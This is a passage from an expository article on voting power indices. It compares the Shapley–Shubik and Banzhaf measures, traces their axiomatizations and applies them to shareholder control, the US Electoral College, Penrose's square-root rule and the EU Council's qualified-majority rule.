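|---|---|---|---|---|
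| 4 | 210 | 24.8 | 1/45,045 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 252 | 29.7 | 1/30,030 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 210 | 24.8 | 1/15,015 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 120 | 14.2 | 1/5,460 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 45 | 5.3 | 1/1,365 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.2 | 1/210 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/15 | 34.0 |

Only one of a permanent member's 848 swings occurs when all 14 other members are in favour, but it provides a third of that member's Shapley–Shubik index. A rotating member cannot change the outcome in that case because the proposal already has enough votes to pass. All its swings come from joining coalitions of eight, where the Shapley weight is close to its minimum. Compared with the absolute Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition a weight of 1/16,384, the Shapley weights make a permanent member's figure almost 4 times as large and a rotating member's nearly two-thirds smaller.

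The mathematician Guillermo Owen found a way to obtain both values from one function, which he published in 1972. Suppose each player i joins independently with probability xi. The expected value of the resulting coalition, as a function of these probabilities, is the multilinear extension of the game. For the three firms it is

> f(x1, x2, x3) = 12x1 + 48x1x2 + 24x1x3 + 24x2x3 + 12x1x2x3

The first 12 is what firm 1 earns alone. The 48 is what firms 1 and 2 earn together beyond what they earn separately, and the next two terms are the corresponding amounts for the other pairs. The last 12 is profit that requires all three firms.

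Firm 1's expected marginal contribution is the slope of f with respect to x1, which is 12 + 48x2 + 24x3 + 12x2x3. If the other two firms each join with probability t, this becomes 12 + 72t + 12t². At t = 1/2 it equals 12 + 36 + 3 = 51, the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average of the slope over all t from 0 to 1. Since t averages 1/2 and t² averages 1/3, this is 12 + 36 + 4 = 52. For firm 2 the slope is 72t + 12t², which gives a Banzhaf value of 39 and a Shapley value of 40. For firm 3 it is 48t + 12t², which gives 27 and 28. The two values differ only because of the t² term, which comes from the profit that requires all three firms.

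*A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (Ryzák and Kroupa, 2026) gives the general rule that if a group of m players earns 1 only when all of them join, each member's Shapley value is 1/m and Banzhaf value is 1/2^(m−1). The two values are equal for one or two players. For three players they are 1/3 and 1/4, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the gain unassigned. That explains the missing 3 million, a quarter of the 12 million that requires all three firms. For ten players the values are 1/10 and 1/512.

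On the Security Council, a rotating member's slope is 84t⁸(1 − t)⁶, and a permanent member's is t⁴ times the probability that at least four of the ten rotating members vote yes. The permanent member's slope is about 10 times the rotating member's at t = 1/2, 450 times at t = 0.8, and 18,000 times at t = 0.9. The ratio grows because nine yes votes become almost certain, so only a veto is likely to stop the proposal. The Shapley–Shubik index includes these near-unanimous votes in its average.

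In 1977, Philip Straffin related the choice between the two indices to assumptions about how voters behave. In his model, each voter has a probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If each voter's probability is drawn separately, every vote is equivalent to a fair coin toss, and a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is its absolute Banzhaf index. If a single draw applies to everyone, that chance is the Shapley–Shubik index, and any two voters agree two-thirds of the time instead of half. The shared probability might describe a council whose members judge proposals by similar standards, so that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone.

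### Sharing the total or respecting mergers

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy symmetry (between interchangeable players), linearity (when games are added or scaled) and the dummy axiom. The Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, and Shapley proved that only his value satisfies all four, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* recounts. The Banzhaf value replaces efficiency with a property about mergers of players.

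Suppose firms 1 and 2 merge, so that they join or stay out together. The merged firm earns 60 alone and 120 with firm 3, and firm 3 earns nothing alone. The merged firm's marginal contributions are therefore 60 and 120, so its Banzhaf value and its Shapley value are both 90.

| Firms that merge | Value of the merged firm | Sum of Banzhaf values before | Sum of Shapley values before |
|---|---|---|---|
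| 1 and 2 | 90 | 51 + 39 = 90 | 52 + 40 = 92 |
| 1 and 3 | 78 | 51 + 27 = 78 | 52 + 28 = 80 |
| 2 and 3 | 66 | 39 + 27 = 66 | 40 + 28 = 68 |

The Banzhaf column matches in any game. If a coalition S contains neither i nor j, each can join it before or after the other. Across their marginal contributions, v(S with i) and v(S with j) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel because Banzhaf weights the contributions equally. This leaves v(S with i and j) − v(S), the merged player's marginal contribution. The Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the terms need not cancel.

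No symmetric value can always divide the full total among the players (efficiency) and also give a merged pair the sum of its members' earlier shares. In a game where three players earn 1 only if all of them join, efficiency and symmetry give each player 1/3. If two of them merge, the game has two interchangeable players who must get 1/2 each, so the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The property covers only the two players that merge. When firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3's Banzhaf value rises from 27 to 30, although firm 3 is not part of the merger. Merging all three firms then gives 90 + 30 = 120, not 117, the sum of their original values. This is also why the bloc of B, C and D in the four-voter game had an index of 1 although its members' separate indices added up to 7/8.

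Mathematicians took three decades to find out how few axioms the Banzhaf value needs. The linearity axiom doesn't work within simple games, because they allow only the values 0 and 1, and adding two games can give a coalition the value 2. The usual substitute is the transfer axiom, which combines any two simple games into two new ones. A coalition wins the first new game if it wins at least one of the original games, and it wins the second only if it wins both. The axiom requires the sum of a player's indices in the new games to equal the sum in the original games.

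In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley combined transfer, symmetry and the dummy axiom with a fourth condition, that the total number of swings determines the sum of the indices. Together the four conditions determine the index, but someone who doubts that power consists of swings has little reason to accept the fourth. In *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), Ehud Lehrer replaced it with the requirement that merging never makes a pair of players worse off. He proved one version of the result for simple games and another, with additivity in place of transfer, for games in general.

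Nowak's 1997 paper *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* drops additivity. Its axioms are symmetry, a dummy axiom, the condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, and the condition that two players who merge get exactly the sum of their separate values. Nowak showed that if the last condition is weakened to Lehrer's, under which merging players are never worse off, the axioms no longer single out the Banzhaf value. Giving each player their smallest marginal contribution satisfies the weaker condition and the other three axioms, but in the three-firm game it gives firm 1 only 12 and the others nothing.

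Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proved that Nowak's list could be cut to two axioms, exact equality under merging and the dummy axiom. The dummy axiom says that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition must receive that amount. Symmetry follows from these two axioms, a fact that Lehrer, Nowak and Casajus himself, in an earlier paper, had overlooked. The case for the Banzhaf value therefore depends almost entirely on whether a merger should leave a pair's combined value unchanged.

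### Rescaling to make the shares add up

Multiplying the Banzhaf values of the three firms by 120/117 gives 52.3, 40 and 27.7, which add up to 120. This rescaling restores efficiency but sacrifices additivity, as Pitz and Ferraz note. Suppose the firms divide their profit in two stages, first the 108 that firm 1 alone and the pairs generate, then the 12 that requires all three. The Banzhaf values in the first stage are 48, 36 and 24, which need no rescaling. In the second they are 3 each, which rescaling raises to 4. The totals are 52, 40 and 28, so firm 1 gets less and firm 3 more than under a single rescaling.

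The normalized index also lacks the merging property that distinguishes the Banzhaf value. When Hempstead's two supervisors voted as a bloc, their combined absolute index stayed the same (15/32 + 13/32 = 14/16). Their share of all swings rose from 54 to 70 per cent only because the merger also changed the other members' swings. A court that compares shares of power with shares of population is using the normalized index.

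### A prize to divide or a decision to influence

If the firms need to divide their 120 million, the Shapley value is the better choice because its shares add up to the total without rescaling. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) likewise describes efficiency as useful for allocating a game's total value to its players. The choice is harder for voting because a vote may not produce anything to divide.

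Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ideas of voting power. One is a player's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides, such as ministerial posts. The other is a player's influence on the decision, whatever its consequences. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, matches power as a prize with the Shapley–Shubik index and power as influence with the Banzhaf index, and adds that Felsenthal and Machover doubted whether the first idea was coherent.

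James Coleman objected in 1971 to using the Shapley–Shubik index for ordinary legislation. A law's consequences, he wrote in a passage that Leech quotes, "cannot be split up among those who constitute the winning coalition". The 1 assigned to a winning coalition only marks it as winning, but the index divides that 1 among the players as if it were a quantity. Coleman also saw no reason to assume that voters join a coalition in an order, or to give a swing more weight because the coalition is very small or very large.

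Coleman's first point is persuasive for the Security Council, because a resolution that imposes sanctions gives the members who voted for it no fixed sum to share. But Straffin's reading weakens his second point, because shared leanings lead to the same weights for each coalition size without assuming a voting order or a prize. Someone who thinks that governments tend to favour or oppose most resolutions together can use the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. Each member's index is then a probability, and the values add up to 1 because exactly one voter is pivotal in each order, not because anyone divides a prize.

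A related disagreement is whether one player can gain power without another losing it. *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* replaces efficiency with the requirement that whenever one player gains power, another loses some, though not necessarily the same amount. Again, only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this requirement together with the transfer, symmetry and dummy axioms. The requirement is natural if power means a share of a prize, but doubtful if it means influence over the outcome. When the rule [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] became [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], every voter's absolute Banzhaf index rose, but the Shapley–Shubik index of each of the first three voters fell from 1/3 to 1/4.

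### A few large voters and very many small ones

The Banzhaf index behaves most strangely in bodies such as companies, where a few large shareholders face thousands of small ones. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, considers three large voters with about 40, 30 and 20 votes, and many small voters who share the remaining 10. A proposal needs 55 of the 100 votes. The table shows the limits of the large voters' indices as the number of small voters grows.

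| Votes of the largest voter | Normalized Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 40 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | about 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Exactly 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Just over 40 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | about 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 |

With exactly 40 votes, the largest voter could raise its normalized index from almost zero to a third by giving up a very small share of its votes. Weber calls such points pitfalls and concludes that only the Shapley–Shubik index is fit to measure power in weighted voting.

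The pitfall occurs because the voters with 30 and 20 votes need exactly 5 more, which is half of the small voters' 10. If those two vote yes and the largest votes no, the outcome depends on whether at least half the small votes are in favour. A million random votes split almost exactly evenly often enough to give each small voter a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. This chance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of small voters, so the sum of their chances grows without limit as their number increases. With a million small voters, the sum is about 100, while the large voters' absolute indices add up to only 1.4. The three large voters together therefore have a normalized index of just over 1 per cent.

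Weber attributes the problem to inconsistent beliefs. If players arrive at random times between 0 and 1, the Shapley value gives the player being evaluated a random arrival time too, whereas the Banzhaf value has that player arrive at exactly 1/2. The Banzhaf value does this for each player in turn, so every player expects to arrive at 1/2 while the others arrive at random. Weber compares adding up the resulting probabilities to adding apples and oranges, because they rest on different expectations.

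His examples are a strong reason not to normalize, but a much weaker objection to the absolute index. One of his theorems shows that the absolute indices of large voters converge to sensible limits even at a pitfall. The largest voter's absolute index rises from 1/2 to 5/8 to 3/4 as its weight passes 40, so giving up votes never helps it. The index still jumps where the Shapley–Shubik index changes smoothly, so a small error in the weights could matter near such a point.

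Leech replies that pitfalls arise only at certain quotas and cause no problem in his study, where a proposal always needs half the votes. Under that rule, a pitfall can arise only if some of the large shareholders together hold exactly half of the large shareholders' votes. This is unlikely with real holdings but possible, for example if two founders own equal numbers of shares and everyone else's holding is tiny.

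Leech also tested the indices on 444 large British companies, using all holdings above 0.25 per cent in 1985 or 1986. Earlier research and stock exchange rules suggested that a shareholder with over 30 per cent usually controls a company, and that one with 20 to 30 per cent often does. He therefore looked for indices close to 1 in these cases. The medians below assume that as few shareholders as possible held the unrecorded shares, and the Banzhaf index is the normalized one.

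| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik index | Median Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The difference is clearest in two companies. The largest shareholder of Sun Life, an insurer, held 22.2 per cent and the next largest 3.5 per cent. At Liberty, the two largest held about 22.6 per cent each. The Banzhaf index of the largest shareholder is 0.98 at Sun Life and 0.20 at Liberty, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.28 and 0.25. Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index for such companies because it barely changes when the largest shareholder has a rival of similar size.

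The Banzhaf index fits the accepted view of control better, but perhaps for the wrong reason. It is close to 1 at Sun Life because it is calculated as if hundreds of small shareholders voted by independent coin tosses, which nearly cancel out and leave the 22 per cent holder to settle almost every vote. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose study of American corporations in the 1920s supplied the 20 per cent threshold, argued that a large shareholder dominates by persuading scattered owners to hand over their proxies. Small shareholders then follow the large one instead of voting independently. If they moved together against the large one, 22 per cent would not be enough to win.

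## Voters in the US Electoral College and the coin-flip assumption

As with Sun Life's small shareholders, the power of every voter in a US presidential election depends on the coin-flip assumption. Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, which has 538 votes. Each state has as many votes as it has members of Congress, which is at least three, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there. A Californian helps to decide a large bloc of votes but shares that decision with millions of others, while a voter in Wyoming has a bigger say over only three votes. Which of them has more power depends on how one assumes everyone else votes.

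### One voter among a million

Suppose N people choose between two candidates by simple majority, and N is odd. One voter decides the outcome when the other N − 1 split evenly, so

> Absolute index of each voter = (even splits of the other N − 1 voters) / 2^(N−1) ≈ √(2/(πN))

With five voters, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so each voter's index is 0.375. The approximation √(2/(πN)) gives 0.357. For any odd number of voters N, the other voters can split evenly in (N − 1)!/[((N − 1)/2)!]² ways. Dividing this by the 2^(N − 1) possible cases and replacing each factorial m! with Stirling's formula, √(2πm)(m/e)^m, gives the approximation when N is large. With 101 voters, it is within 0.3 per cent of the exact figure. With a million voters, it gives 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250.

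This is Penrose's square-root law, from his 1946 paper. A million voters form 2^1,000,000 coalitions, a number with 301,030 digits, but nobody has to list them because the voters are interchangeable and one formula gives the index for all of them. The normalized index would be useless here, since it gives each voter exactly one millionth, whatever the chance of deciding the outcome.

The chance is as high as one in 1,250 because coin tosses rarely stray far from an even split. The number of heads in a million tosses has a standard deviation of 500, so it nearly always falls between 498,500 and 501,500, and an even split is the most likely result. Quadrupling the number of voters doubles the width of this range and halves each voter's chance.

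### Banzhaf's two steps

In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf treated a presidential election as a vote within a vote. A voter decides the election by deciding the state when the state's bloc decides the Electoral College:

> Voter's power = √(2/(πn)) × absolute index of the state, where n is the state's population

A computer calculated the Banzhaf indices of the 50 states and the District of Columbia without listing their 2^51 coalitions. A voter's chance of deciding the election is the chance of deciding the state's result multiplied by the chance that the state decides the Electoral College. Miller explains in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways* that we can multiply the two because, when voters choose by coin flip, a tie within one state doesn't affect the results in the others.

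The 3.312 in Banzhaf's title is the ratio of a New Yorker's voting power to that of a voter in the District of Columbia. New York had 22 times as many people in the 1960 census, so a New Yorker's chance of deciding the local result was smaller by a factor of 4.7, the square root of 22. But New York had 43 electoral votes to the District's three, which made it about 15.5 times as likely to decide the election, and 15.5/4.7 is about 3.3.

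Banzhaf traced this advantage to bloc voting. If three voters in a large electorate had to cast their votes as a bloc, following the majority among them, each would control the bloc's three votes half the time, which is worth 1.5 votes. In a bloc of five, each member controls five votes 3/8 of the time, which is worth 1.9 votes, and in a bloc of nine the figure is 2.5. The advantage grows because the bloc's votes increase in proportion to its membership, while each member's control shrinks only with the square root of membership.

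He made the same comparison for two reforms then before Congress. Under the proportional plan, each state would divide its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote. Under the district plan, each congressional district would choose one elector and each state would choose two more. Each column of the table is scaled so that the least favoured voters in the country have a value of 1.

| Voter's home | Existing system | Proportional plan | District plan |
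|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3.31 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| California | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alaska | 1.84 | 5.21 | 3.08 |
| Nebraska | 1.23 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| District of Columbia | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.67 |

Both reforms would have moved the advantage to the small states, and Banzhaf concluded that only a direct national vote would give everyone equal power. The ratios in the last column are roughly right, but the calculation behind them contains an error, which went unnoticed because Banzhaf published only the ratios. He added a voter's chance of deciding the election through the district to the chance of deciding it through the state, as if each person cast two votes. Miller found that this makes the average voter more powerful than under a direct national vote. That is impossible, because Felsenthal and Machover had proved that no ordinary voting system gives a higher average than a direct vote.

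Banzhaf expected critics to call the measure too theoretical. He answered that it describes the power built into the rules, which is the part lawmakers can correct. He answered the complaint that ties rarely happen by saying that engineers measure a rope's strength at its breaking point. He also looked for signs of the inequality in real campaigns. Candidates seemed to spend more per person in large states, and parties tended to nominate politicians from those states. He called this partial confirmation of his analysis.

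### Are large elections closer?

The square-root law implies that larger electorates should have much closer elections in percentage terms, which anyone can check against election results. If voters toss coins, the winner's average lead in a state with a million voters is about 800 votes, or 0.08 per cent. In a state with 100 million voters, it would be 0.008 per cent.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip assumption on the presidential vote in every state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the percentage lead is proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters. α would be −0.5 if votes were coin tosses and 0 if the size of the electorate made no difference. The best fit was −0.16. At that rate, an electorate 100 times as large has about half the percentage lead, compared with a tenth under coin tosses.

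They repeated the test on elections to both chambers of US state legislatures (1984–90), the US House of Representatives (1896–1992) and the US Senate (1988–96), and on national elections in Europe (1950–98). They excluded contests in which the loser got less than 10 per cent of the vote. In every group α was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and they estimated it at about −0.1 overall.

They calculate a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote by dividing the probability density of a party's vote share at 50 per cent by n. Suppose forecasters expect a party to win 52 per cent of a million votes, with a standard error of 3 points. The density at 50 per cent is then about 10.6, so a voter's chance is about 10.6 in a million, against 800 in a million under coin tosses. If the forecast is no more precise in larger states, the density stays the same and the chance falls as 1/n. Gelman and colleagues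 estimate that it falls as about 1/n^0.9, because real elections get slightly closer as n grows. Quadrupling the electorate then cuts the chance by over 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under coin tosses.

Disputed counts, such as Florida's in 2000, don't undermine this calculation. If recounts and lawsuits settle any result within 1,000 votes of a tie, a single vote may shift the odds only slightly, but a result in that range is far more likely than an exact tie. These two effects cancel.

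Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote by congressional district, shifted each year's figures so that the country split evenly, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. In this simulation α was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tosses imply. The square-root law therefore holds even without coin-tossing individuals, as long as a large state behaves like a collection of unrelated pieces. Real states do not, because a recession or a scandal moves many districts in the same direction, which the law leaves out. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its result was not appreciably easier to forecast.

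If a voter's chance of deciding the state falls roughly as 1/n, and the state's chance of deciding the election is roughly proportional to its electoral votes, then every voter has about the same power when electoral votes are proportional to population. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair". The Electoral College gives small states somewhat more than a proportional share. In forecasts for the elections from 1952 to 1992, voters in the smallest states therefore had a slightly better chance than others of deciding the result, while voters in large states had no general advantage.

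### Two assumptions about shared opinion

In *"One Man, One Vote" Part 1*, De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2020) applied three models to the 2010 census, none of which uses election results or favours either candidate. Their work makes it harder to defend the coin-flip assumption by saying that Banzhaf never meant to describe real elections and that a neutral judgement of the rules has to start from equal probabilities.

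| Model | How voters choose | Chance of deciding one's own state | Most and least favoured voters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Each tosses a fair coin | √(2/(πn)) | California, Montana | 3.4 |
| Shapley–Shubik | One unknown probability for the whole country | 1/n | California, Montana | 3.3 |
| May | A separate unknown probability for each state | 1/n | Wyoming, New York | 3.5 |

The third model comes from Kenneth May, who used it in the 1940s to study how often the winner of the popular vote loses the election. As in Straffin's account of the Shapley–Shubik index, each unknown probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so every possible vote total for a candidate is equally likely. The other n − 1 voters in a state can produce n totals, from 0 to n − 1, and only one of them is a tie, so a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is 1/n.

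Banzhaf and May reach opposite conclusions only because they treat voters within a state differently. In both models each state is equally likely to go to either candidate, independently of the rest, so each state has the same index in both. New York's index is 9.9 times Wyoming's, and its population is 34.2 times as large. Banzhaf divides 9.9 by the square root of 34.2, which is 5.8, giving a New Yorker 1.7 times the power of a Wyoming voter. May divides 9.9 by 34.2 itself, giving a Wyoming voter almost 3.5 times the power of a New Yorker.

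The agreement between the first two models is more puzzling, because the Shapley–Shubik voters do share a leaning. Guillermo Owen found the same agreement in 1975, when he calculated 3.287 for New York, compared with Banzhaf's 3.312. The likely reason is that one person can decide a national election only if the country is almost evenly divided. If voters in every state share the same probability of choosing a candidate, a nearly even split requires that probability to be very close to 1/2, which practically makes each vote a fair coin toss. De Mouzon and colleagues prove that the ratios converge in a simplified version, where the probability comes from a finite list that includes 1/2. For the original model, they rely on a trillion simulated elections.

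Which voters the Electoral College favours therefore depends on whether states swing separately or together, and not just on whether voters share opinions. De Mouzon and colleagues suspect that the advantage passes from large states to small ones at some intermediate level of correlation between states, but they don't identify that level. American states swing partly together and partly separately, and the forecasts that Gelman and colleagues used, which allow for national, regional and state swings, put voters close to equality.

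### Judging a constitution without knowing the voters

The fullest defence of the coin-flip assumption is *The voting power approach* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003), a reply to another critic, Max Albert, who had objected that the theory of voting power neither predicts nor explains anything. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the theory is mainly a tool for designing constitutions. When the European Union gave France and Italy equal votes because their populations were similar, it equalized the part of their power that comes from the rules. It was not trying to make them equally influential in practice, and could not have done so. To measure the part that comes from the rules, they argue, we have to disregard everything we know about the voters' interests, their alliances and the proposals before them, which they call going behind a "veil of ignorance".

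Leech (2003), in *The utility of the voting power approach*, likewise separates measures of power under the rules from measures of power in practice, and thinks the coin-flip assumption may suit one but not the other. In a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, he justifies counting every combination of votes equally on the grounds that each voter has the right to choose either way.

Albert also asked why ignorance should make every combination of votes equally likely, rather than every total number of yes votes. Felsenthal and Machover reply with an example of 20 voters. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, but exactly ten can vote yes in 184,756 ways. They say that someone who knew nothing about the voters would be foolish to bet on both results at the same odds.

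The coin-flip assumption is right if voters are independent. But if a bent coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, then every total from 0 to 20 heads is equally likely in 20 tosses, so 20 heads is as likely as ten. A designer behind the veil of ignorance can't know which way a country's voters will lean, but that doesn't justify assuming that they have no lean.

Gelman and colleagues similarly say that treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes equally. They accept that a constitution should ignore passing political preferences, and note that nobody proposes giving Utah or Massachusetts extra electoral votes for being far from the political centre. But they object to ignoring a pattern that appeared in every voting system they examined.

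The a priori defence works for France and Italy, because any model that treats countries alike will give equal power to two countries with equal populations and equal votes. It can't determine how many more votes Germany should have than Malta, because that depends on how fast a citizen's influence shrinks as the country grows, and the square-root rule follows only if voters share no leanings. The theory's defenders also don't always rely on a priori reasoning. Banzhaf cited campaign spending in his support, and Felsenthal and Machover say the theory makes at least one testable prediction, that an enlarged EU Council would tend towards deadlock under the high quota agreed at Nice in 2000. Defenders who count successful predictions as evidence for the theory have to accept failed ones as evidence against it.

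The assumption also matters more in larger electorates. In the four-member game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], raising everyone's probability of voting yes from 0.50 to 0.51 changes A's chance of deciding the outcome from 0.625 to 0.627. For a million voters, de Mouzon and colleagues give this chance as √(2/(πn)) × (4p(1 − p))^((n−1)/2), where n is the number of voters and p is the probability of voting yes. The same change in p lowers it from 0.0008 to about 10^−90. The index can therefore reasonably summarize a county board's rules even though the square-root law is a poor guide to the power of citizens. The evidence of Gelman and colleagues concerns popular elections, and they barely address Banzhaf's other step, from electoral votes to the power of states.

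### Square-root weights for the European Union

Penrose drew a practical rule from his law. If a citizen's influence at home falls with the square root of the population, a country's power in an international assembly should rise with the square root, so that the two effects cancel. A nation of 400 million has a hundred times the population of a nation of 4 million but would get only ten times the votes. Penrose had the United Nations in mind. It never adopted the idea, but the International Genetics Federation and the International Mycological Association adopted square-root voting.

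Słomczyński and Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, revived the rule for the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (2018, first published in 2006) gives each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population. Voting power doesn't usually match weight, as Nassau County discovered, so the two scholars looked for a quota that would make them match. For the 25 members of the time, the ratio of power to weight was almost exactly 1 for every country when the quota was about 62 per cent of the total weight. The media named the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise.

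With weights w1, ..., wn that add up to 1, a good approximation to the best quota is

> q = ½ × (1 + √(w1² + ... + wn²))

If each country votes by coin toss, the combined weight of the yes votes averages half the total, with a standard deviation of half the square root in the formula. The quota is therefore one standard deviation above the average. The bell curve of possible totals is almost straight at that point, so a country with twice the weight has nearly twice the chance of casting the deciding vote. *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007) puts the quota at 61.57 per cent for the 27 members of 2007, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia.

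He supports the scheme but advises against insisting on that figure. Any quota between about 55 and 69 per cent works almost as well with the same weights, so the choice can serve other aims. A low quota makes laws easier to pass and gives citizens more power on average, while a higher one protects the status quo. The four largest members wanted about 67 per cent so that together they could block a proposal.

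The choice of weights makes far more difference. Słomczyński and Życzkowski used population figures of 82.5 million for Germany, 38.2 million for Poland and 0.4 million for Malta. The table compares their rule with strict proportionality and with weights based on the 1/n^0.9 estimate of Gelman and colleagues, who hesitated to recommend such an inelegant rule.

| Votes for every 100 of Germany's | Poland | Malta |
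|---|---|---|
| Square root of population | 68 | 7.0 |
| Population to the power 0.9 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Population | 46 | 0.5 |

The square-root weights equalize citizens' power only if the square-root law holds, meaning that a citizen's influence within their own country falls as 1/√n, where n is the population. If influence falls as 1/n^0.9 instead, the weights give a Maltese citizen about eight times the power of a German one, and if it falls as 1/n, about 14 times. In the data of Gelman and colleagues, European elections were closer to the 1/n case than to coin tosses.

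Penrose's other argument for the square-root rule, which doesn't involve deciding votes, fails on the same evidence. It gives each country votes in proportion to its government's winning margin, counted in people. A government that wins by 51 to 49 per cent, for example, has a margin of 2 per cent of its voters. Under the coin-flip assumption, this margin grows with the square root of the population. But Gelman and colleagues point out that it grows in proportion to the population if percentage leads don't depend on population size.

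Poland had good reason to prefer square-root voting. The rival rule, from the EU's failed constitution, required a majority of countries that also represented a large majority of the population. By the normalized Banzhaf index, Poland would have 5.9 per cent of the power under that rule, against 6.5 per cent with square-root weights. The constitution's rule would give Germany 11.9 per cent instead of 9.5 and Malta 1.6 instead of 0.7, while every country from Spain's size down to Ireland's would have less power than with square-root weights. Machover recounts that Poland was almost alone in arguing for square-root voting at the EU summit in June 2007, and the other governments kept the constitution's rule.

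## The EU Council and the cost of listing every coalition

The voting rule that EU governments kept in 2007 took effect in the Council in November 2014. The Council's 27 members all have different populations, so they don't fall into two interchangeable groups as the members of the Security Council do. A computer can still find their indices by checking every coalition. But each extra player doubles the number of coalitions, so this method soon becomes impractical for larger games or when evaluating a single coalition is slow.

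### Fifteen countries and 65 per cent of the population

The Council adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation by this rule, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. A proposal from the European Commission has to meet two conditions:

- at least 55 per cent of the members, which means 15 of the 27, vote in favour
- those members represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population

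A group needs at least four members to block a proposal, so a proposal with 24 votes in favour passes even if its supporters represent less than 65 per cent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so each member has only two choices and the rule is a simple game.

For votes in 2026, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the EU's population at 452,162,974 and the threshold at 293,905,933. By these figures, 20 groups of three countries have over 35 per cent of the population and could block a proposal without the exception. Germany and France together have 33.65 per cent, so they could block with any third country at least as large as Bulgaria. The exception turns 20 losing coalitions into winning ones, but researchers usually ignore it.

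Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, ignored it when they calculated these indices from Eurostat's population figures for 2023:

| Member | Normalized Banzhaf (%) | Shapley–Shubik (%) | Share of EU population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.21 | 18.14 | 18.81 |
| France | 10.08 | 13.60 | 15.18 |
| Poland | 6.21 | 6.64 | 8.20 |
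| Belgium | 3.08 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Ireland | 2.30 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Luxembourg | 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Malta | 1.74 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

Germany has about 150 times Malta's population but only seven times its power by the Banzhaf index. If power were proportional to the square root of population, Germany would have about 12 times Malta's power. Malta owes nearly all its power to the first condition, under which it counts as much as Germany. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) separates the two conditions, using older population figures. If only population counted, Germany would have 18.2 per cent of the power and Malta 0.09 per cent. With both conditions, Germany has 11.9 per cent and Malta 1.7 per cent.

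They also found that the UK's departure reduced the normalized indices of the eight smallest members, although one fewer country shared the power. This happened because the 55 per cent of countries that a proposal needs is rounded up to a whole number, which fell from 16 (15.4 of 28) to 15 (14.85 of 27). The condition on the number of countries became easier to meet, which shifted power towards the countries with large populations. Poland's normalized index rose by 29 per cent and Malta's fell by 4 per cent. If the Council had continued to require 16 countries, Malta's would have risen by 24 per cent and Germany's would have fallen by 3 per cent.

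Here too, comparing normalized indices across a rule change is misleading. Malta's share fell, but by the same calculations the sum of all members' absolute indices rose by about 5 per cent, so Malta can still change the outcome about as often as before.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always rank the players of a single weighted voting game in the same order. The Council's rule combines two such games, and Kovács and colleagues found a case where the rankings differ. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together, their bloc would have more power than Germany by the Banzhaf index, at 14.9 per cent, but less by the Shapley–Shubik index, at 14.4 per cent.

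Only 13.2 per cent of coalitions in the EU Council win, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023). Under the earlier rule agreed at Nice, the share was about 2 per cent, according to *Invariably suboptimal* (Kirsch and Langner, 2010). This low share helps to explain why Felsenthal and Machover expected deadlock.

### Going through every coalition

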